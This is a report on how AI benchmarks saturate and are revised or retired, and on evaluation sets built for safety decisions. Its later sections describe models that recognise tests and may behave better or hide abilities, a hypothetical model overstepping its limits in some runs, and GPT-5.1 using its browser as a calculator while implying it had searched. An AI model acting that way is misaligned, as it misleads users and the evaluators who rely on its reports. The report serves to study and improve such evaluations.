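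This argument works best for sets that represent a specific job. A set meant to track the most capable systems needs items those systems still get wrong, and its builder has to replace it when those items run out. The argument also holds only if the items cover the job. If the set contains no photographs, a model could get 97% of ordinary letters right and still fail whenever a tenant attaches a photograph of the lease. Akhtar and colleagues warn that models with similar scores may still differ in how well they handle unusual input.

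A builder who still needs to compare models can add more items of the same kind if the models disagree often and the set is small. A harder tier helps when the models pass nearly everything, but it can be too hard, as when four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested on open Erdős problems scored zero. A builder can reduce this risk by trying a few dozen candidate items first and including several levels of difficulty. The harder tier should have its own score, because mixing it into the old total would make the models appear to have become worse.

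The builder can also keep the items and measure something else, such as reliability. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code, and 99.2% when given up to four attempts. The second figure leaves almost no room for improvement, but the builder could instead count the tasks that a model solves on all four attempts. If each attempt at each task had an independent 88% chance of success, that would be about 60%. This figure is also more useful for an office that sends out replies every day.

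Time and cost can separate models with equal scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on using a computer, OpenAI estimates that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Such figures soon go out of date because they depend on the provider's equipment and prices, so a builder should record when they were measured. A builder should also report them with the share of correct answers, since a model can be fast and cheap because it gives up quickly.

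A saturated set can still be used to check for regressions, which are losses of abilities a model used to have. If a company updates its model and the new version fails 17 of the city's items that the old one passed, but passes only 3 that the old one failed, chance would rarely produce such a difference. The check takes little work because the items and keys already exist. It is less useful for leaked items, since a model may remember their answers even after it has become worse at the task.

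Full retirement is best when the answer keys are unreliable and would take too much work to repair, when tenants no longer write the kind of letter the set contains, or when nobody is willing to maintain it. The builder should then say publicly that new scores on the set no longer mean much, and keep the items and old results so that researchers can recheck earlier claims. If the set was secret, the builder can also publish it so that outsiders can look for errors that affected past rankings.

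Public bodies may find it harder to retire a set. Akhtar and colleagues point out that regulations with fixed lists of benchmarks often cannot be updated as fast as the benchmarks lose their value. They consider saturation on a flawed set the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a model's abilities has been settled. A regulation could avoid fixed lists by specifying the properties a set must have and leaving the choice of set to a body that can revise it every few months.

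### A retirement rule and an invented leaderboard

Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to write criteria for revising and retiring a set while they design it. The city could adopt the following rule before its first release. The rule uses a margin of 5 points because the city has decided that a smaller difference between models would not affect which one it buys.

1. At each review, outside lawyers blind-solve every item that all five leading models failed and a random sample of 60 others. They correct the keys before anyone compares the models.
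2. The city stops ranking models on the set if it can rule out, with 95% confidence, that the first model is 5 points or more better than the fifth, and if the best model is less than 5 points below the error ceiling.
3. If the scores are close but the city cannot rule out a difference of 5 points, it adds items.
4. Any topic on which the best model fails more than one item in ten stays in use.
5. If the best model does clearly worse on 60 new letters than on the set, the city renews the set instead of retiring it.
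6. The city acts only if two reviews, six months apart, lead to the same result.

The second condition requires evidence that the models are nearly equal. A rule that retires a set whenever the difference between models is not statistically significant would retire small sets first, because hardly any difference is significant on 30 items.

Suppose that in March five models have these scores on the 294 items:

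| Model | Correct before the review | Correct after the review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 276 (93.9%) | 284 (96.6%) |
| B | 275 (93.5%) | 283 (96.3%) |
| C | 273 (92.9%) | 281 (95.6%) |
| D | 272 (92.5%) | 280 (95.2%) |
| E | 270 (91.8%) | 278 (94.6%) |

All five models were marked wrong on the same 12 items. The lawyers found that 8 of these had wrong answer keys and that all five models had answered them correctly. A model that answered every item correctly would therefore have scored only 97.3%, and much of the models' apparent remaining weakness was due to the lawyers' mistakes. The lawyers found no further errors in a sample of 60 other items.

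After the corrections, A leads E by 6 items, or 2.0 points. A solves 12 items that E fails, and E solves 6 that A fails. These 18 disagreements give a 95% confidence interval of −0.8 to 4.9 points for A's lead, so the city can narrowly rule out a difference of 5 points. A is also only 3.4 points below a perfect score, so both parts of the second condition hold. The saturation index would have helped little here, because it is 0.92 with the reduced size and 0.23 with the full one.

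The fourth condition changes the decision. Six of A's 10 remaining failures are on the 30 eviction letters, so it fails 20% of them. With so few letters, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. A fails only 4 of the other 264 items. The fifth condition gives no reason to renew the set, because A answers 57 of the 60 new letters (95%) correctly.

If the September review has the same result, the city will stop ranking models on deposits, repairs and rent increases and choose among the five by price and speed. It will rerun those 264 items whenever a company updates its model. The lawyers will spend their time collecting 200 more eviction letters, where a wrong reply does the most harm and the models still make mistakes.

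## Building sets for safety decisions

If five models pass the city's set, the city can choose among them on price, but a developer that built a set to show that models can't help anyone attack a power grid loses that evidence when they pass. Anyone who builds such a safety set has to know which safety claim a low score would support, and what other evidence to rely on once scores are no longer low.

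### What a failure can rule out

Suppose an attacker must find an unknown flaw in a control program, write code that exploits it, and stay unnoticed for a week. If a model can't find such flaws, it can't carry out the attack alone. Finding them doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because it may still fail at the other two steps, but the flaw-finding task no longer rules the attack out.

The tasks must be hard enough that current models might fail them, but no harder than the attack itself. A model that can't solve one of Erdős's problems may still find a flaw in an old control program. The most useful tasks are therefore the hardest of the steps that the attacker can't avoid.

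A failure is also evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model fully attempted the task. A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that can't do it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on, and to check that the provider isn't serving a degraded version.

A model that fails all 60 tasks in a random sample could still have a true success rate of about 5%. At that success rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked will almost certainly succeed.

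### Upper bounds are running out

Anthropic could use test results to rule out certain abilities in its earlier models. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no, according to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it. The researchers knew the work well, but they were few and worked for the company whose model they were judging.

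By September the question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A safety claim needs a maximum, which this estimate doesn't provide.

Some evaluators conclude that fixed sets will soon be unable to rule out dangerous abilities, because harder tasks take more work to build. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of their work, even if nobody fails. Models may pass the new tasks before the set is finished.

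One alternative is to compare people who work with a model to people who work without it. Such trials measure more directly how much a model helps, but they can take months, and the developer may have released a stronger model by then.

The argument is strongest for software and research. Models have been much weaker at some other skills. METR (2026) reported in January that the tasks models could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of poor perception. An evaluator may still be able to rule out a harm that depends on one of these weaker skills, but has to repeat the test with each new model.

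### How METR builds and times its tasks

METR's set for software and research skills is the best-documented example of a set reaching its limit. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs can grade them. Many belong to HCAST, a collection of 189 tasks in 78 families, of which METR has published 11, according to *Think Fast* (2026). One task, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

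METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in 8 and 18 hours, the result is √(8 × 18) = 12 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the original suite, excluding the shortest tasks.

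Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since somebody who gives up after 10 hours would have needed longer to finish. But METR thinks its times are too long for professionals who already know the project. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. A biased sample matters more when setting a safety limit in human hours than when ranking models.

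Each model attempts every task six times. People check runs that look like cheating, and METR then fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

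### Too few long tasks

METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, one fewer than before, and the other 26 have estimated times. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

Long tasks are scarce because each one needs a specialist who is free for days and able to finish it. The task also has to be a single piece of work, not a collection of short problems. It has to be clear enough for a newcomer to attempt and for a program to grade, which is harder to arrange for a week-long task than for an hour-long one.

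The shortage of long tasks hardly affects results for weak models, which fail many of the shorter tasks. For a model that solves nearly everything, the few longest tasks determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If it solves 3 of 5 such tasks, its true success rate on tasks that long could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
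|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The first three rows come from METR's January table, which predates a correction in March. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Suppose a company had promised extra security for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. The estimate of 12 hours would suggest that Opus 4.6 was well below the limit, but the interval includes values above it. A safety decision should use the upper end of the interval.

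In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. It also said the suite could still identify a much more capable model, according to The Decoder. Evaluators can therefore still use the suite as an alarm, but no longer for precise reassurance.

The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. After the January changes to the task suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and one estimate for GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes part of the shift to adding tasks without rigid selection criteria, which probably gave the new tasks a slightly different mix of difficulty. Where the time a human needs for a task was itself estimated, an error in that estimate also changes the task's position on the scale.

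The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

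METR published a new suite with much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish some that take a person about a working week. METR also added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Models can still fail tasks like this, but people have to grade them.

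A model with a horizon of a week can't necessarily replace a researcher for a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run models. The company's tasks often depend on knowledge of a project, which METR's self-contained tasks don't require.

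### Answer keys for conduct

Safety decisions also depend on how a model behaves. Tests of conduct cover refusal, honesty and staying within authorised limits, and their answer keys depend on judgement. Suppose a tenant writes to the city's advice office that her landlord "will regret this", and asks for his home address so she can send him a formal notice. One rater wants the model to give the address because it is already in her lease, and another wants it to refuse because of the threat.

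The builder should keep each rater's verdict, reason and background. The reasons show why raters disagree. If they made different assumptions about the facts, the builder can add the missing fact or accept a reply that asks for it. If they read one of the office's rules differently, the office has to clarify it. If they weigh the tenant's needs and the landlord's safety differently, the split is itself a result, and it would be hidden if an adjudicator picked one side.

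Hiding splits among raters can change a ranking. Suppose five raters all agree on 160 of 200 items and split three to two on the other 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the raters on the 160 unanimous items | 152 (95%) | 144 (90%) |
| Matches the majority on the 40 split items | 20 | 30 |
| Total with majority keys | 86% | 87% |

Model B has the higher total score, although model A does better on the items where the raters agree. The builder should report those items separately from the ones where raters disagree, because breaking a rule that every rater accepts is a failure, while an answer that matches two of five raters may only reflect a difference of opinion.

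### How ATBench checked its labels

ATBench, the set of 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents using tools, tests whether a model can recognise unsafe conduct by an agent. Li and colleagues reduced the room for interpretation by having reviewers answer three questions in a fixed order: what first introduced the risk, which unsafe act followed, and what harm resulted. Reviewers had to choose one main label for each question, even when several applied.

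Two people reviewed each record independently, and a third settled disagreements. All five reviewers were computer-science graduate students from the team that built the set. They changed four verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe, then corrected the detailed labels of the unsafe records. In a separate study, three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe records themselves, which gave 150 answers for each kind of label.

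| Label | Changed in the audit, out of 497 | Different from the final label in the study, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | 64 (13%) | 23 (15%) |
| Type of failure | 67 (13%) | 49 (33%) |
| Resulting harm | 34 (7%) | 23 (15%) |

People who chose their own label for the type of failure disagreed with the final label far more often than the auditors had changed it. One reason may be that the auditors saw the existing labels. Some of the 14 types of failure are also close in meaning, so two careful people can choose differently. The study can't separate these explanations.

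The best model matched the failure label in 16.5% of cases, compared with 67.3% for the students, so ambiguous labels don't fully explain the models' low scores. But if a future model reaches 70%, further gains may mean only that it has learned the builders' preferences. The published totals don't include how often the two reviewers disagreed, which would help readers judge the score at which this begins.

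### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, or hide an ability. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored models and people on the chance of rating a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on agent transcripts than on chats. Models could tell the two apart when asked, but the result doesn't show that they did so unprompted or changed their behaviour.

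Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. The International Network advises evaluators to report such remarks with the results, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 3 of 300 runs where it mentions being tested and in 42 of 700 where it doesn't. The overall rate is 4.5%, but the 6% in the second group may be closer to the rate in real use. The two groups may also contain different items, since models probably notice the crudest traps most often. For a fairer comparison, evaluators can remove the suspicious details from the same items and run them again.

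These tests therefore need to be realistic to be representative. An invented company with round numbers and a password in the first file the agent opens differs from real work in ways that can affect the result. Three graduate students rated the realism of ATBench's records at an average of 4.09 out of 5. A stricter check would mix test records with real ones and ask people and models to tell them apart. Ideally, they would score 0.5, no better than chance.

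Developers can also build tests from real conversations. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation just before the old model's reply, and have the new model write that reply instead. OpenAI described such tests in December 2025 and reported using them to find that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for information.

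When a test opens with a real past conversation, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But an older model wrote the earlier replies, and an agent's tools have to be simulated if the original files or websites are no longer available. A developer also needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing behavior that occurs once in 10,000. Outsiders rarely have access to that many. Past conversations also contain few examples of what people will try once models can do more.

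### Reviewing hazardous items

Some items, such as questions about making a pathogen more infectious, are too dangerous to publish. Evaluators can adapt the procedure for the foundation's secret medicine questions, but a leak of these items could help an attacker as well as spoil the test.

1. A government body or another trusted organisation vets a small group of specialists from more than one institution.
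2. They solve the items blind on isolated computers. Each sees only the items in their own field, so that few people can piece together a complete method.
3. The same protection covers models' responses and grading notes, because a correct response is as dangerous as the key.
4. For each hazardous item, the specialists write a harmless one that needs the same skill, for instance with a bacterium that can't infect people.
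5. A safety officer removes dangerous details from the review before publication, but may not change the error rate or the conclusions.

Outsiders can then solve the harmless items, check their answer keys and test models on them. They can also compare the published number of errors with the number of items reviewed, look up the reviewers' employers, and use digital fingerprints to confirm that nobody changed the items later. They can't check whether the answer keys for the hazardous items are right, or whether the harmless items are as hard as the hazardous ones. A second vetted group that hasn't seen the first group's findings could solve a random sample of the hazardous items.

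Two reviews of Anthropic's models show why it matters who controls the final text, although they concerned company secrets rather than dangerous recipes. METR (2026) checked Opus 5.5 before its release, with 10 business days of access and five tasks. METR wrote the summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all this at the top, but readers can't see what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

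*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes the second review, which lasted 11 weeks and covered internal data. Anthropic had set a limit at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and in August it said that it didn't believe its models had reached it. METR estimated that progress by October was about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. When hazardous items have to be redacted, reviewers could at least publish a list of every cut, with its length, the reason for it and who ordered it, and say whether the remaining text still supports their conclusion.
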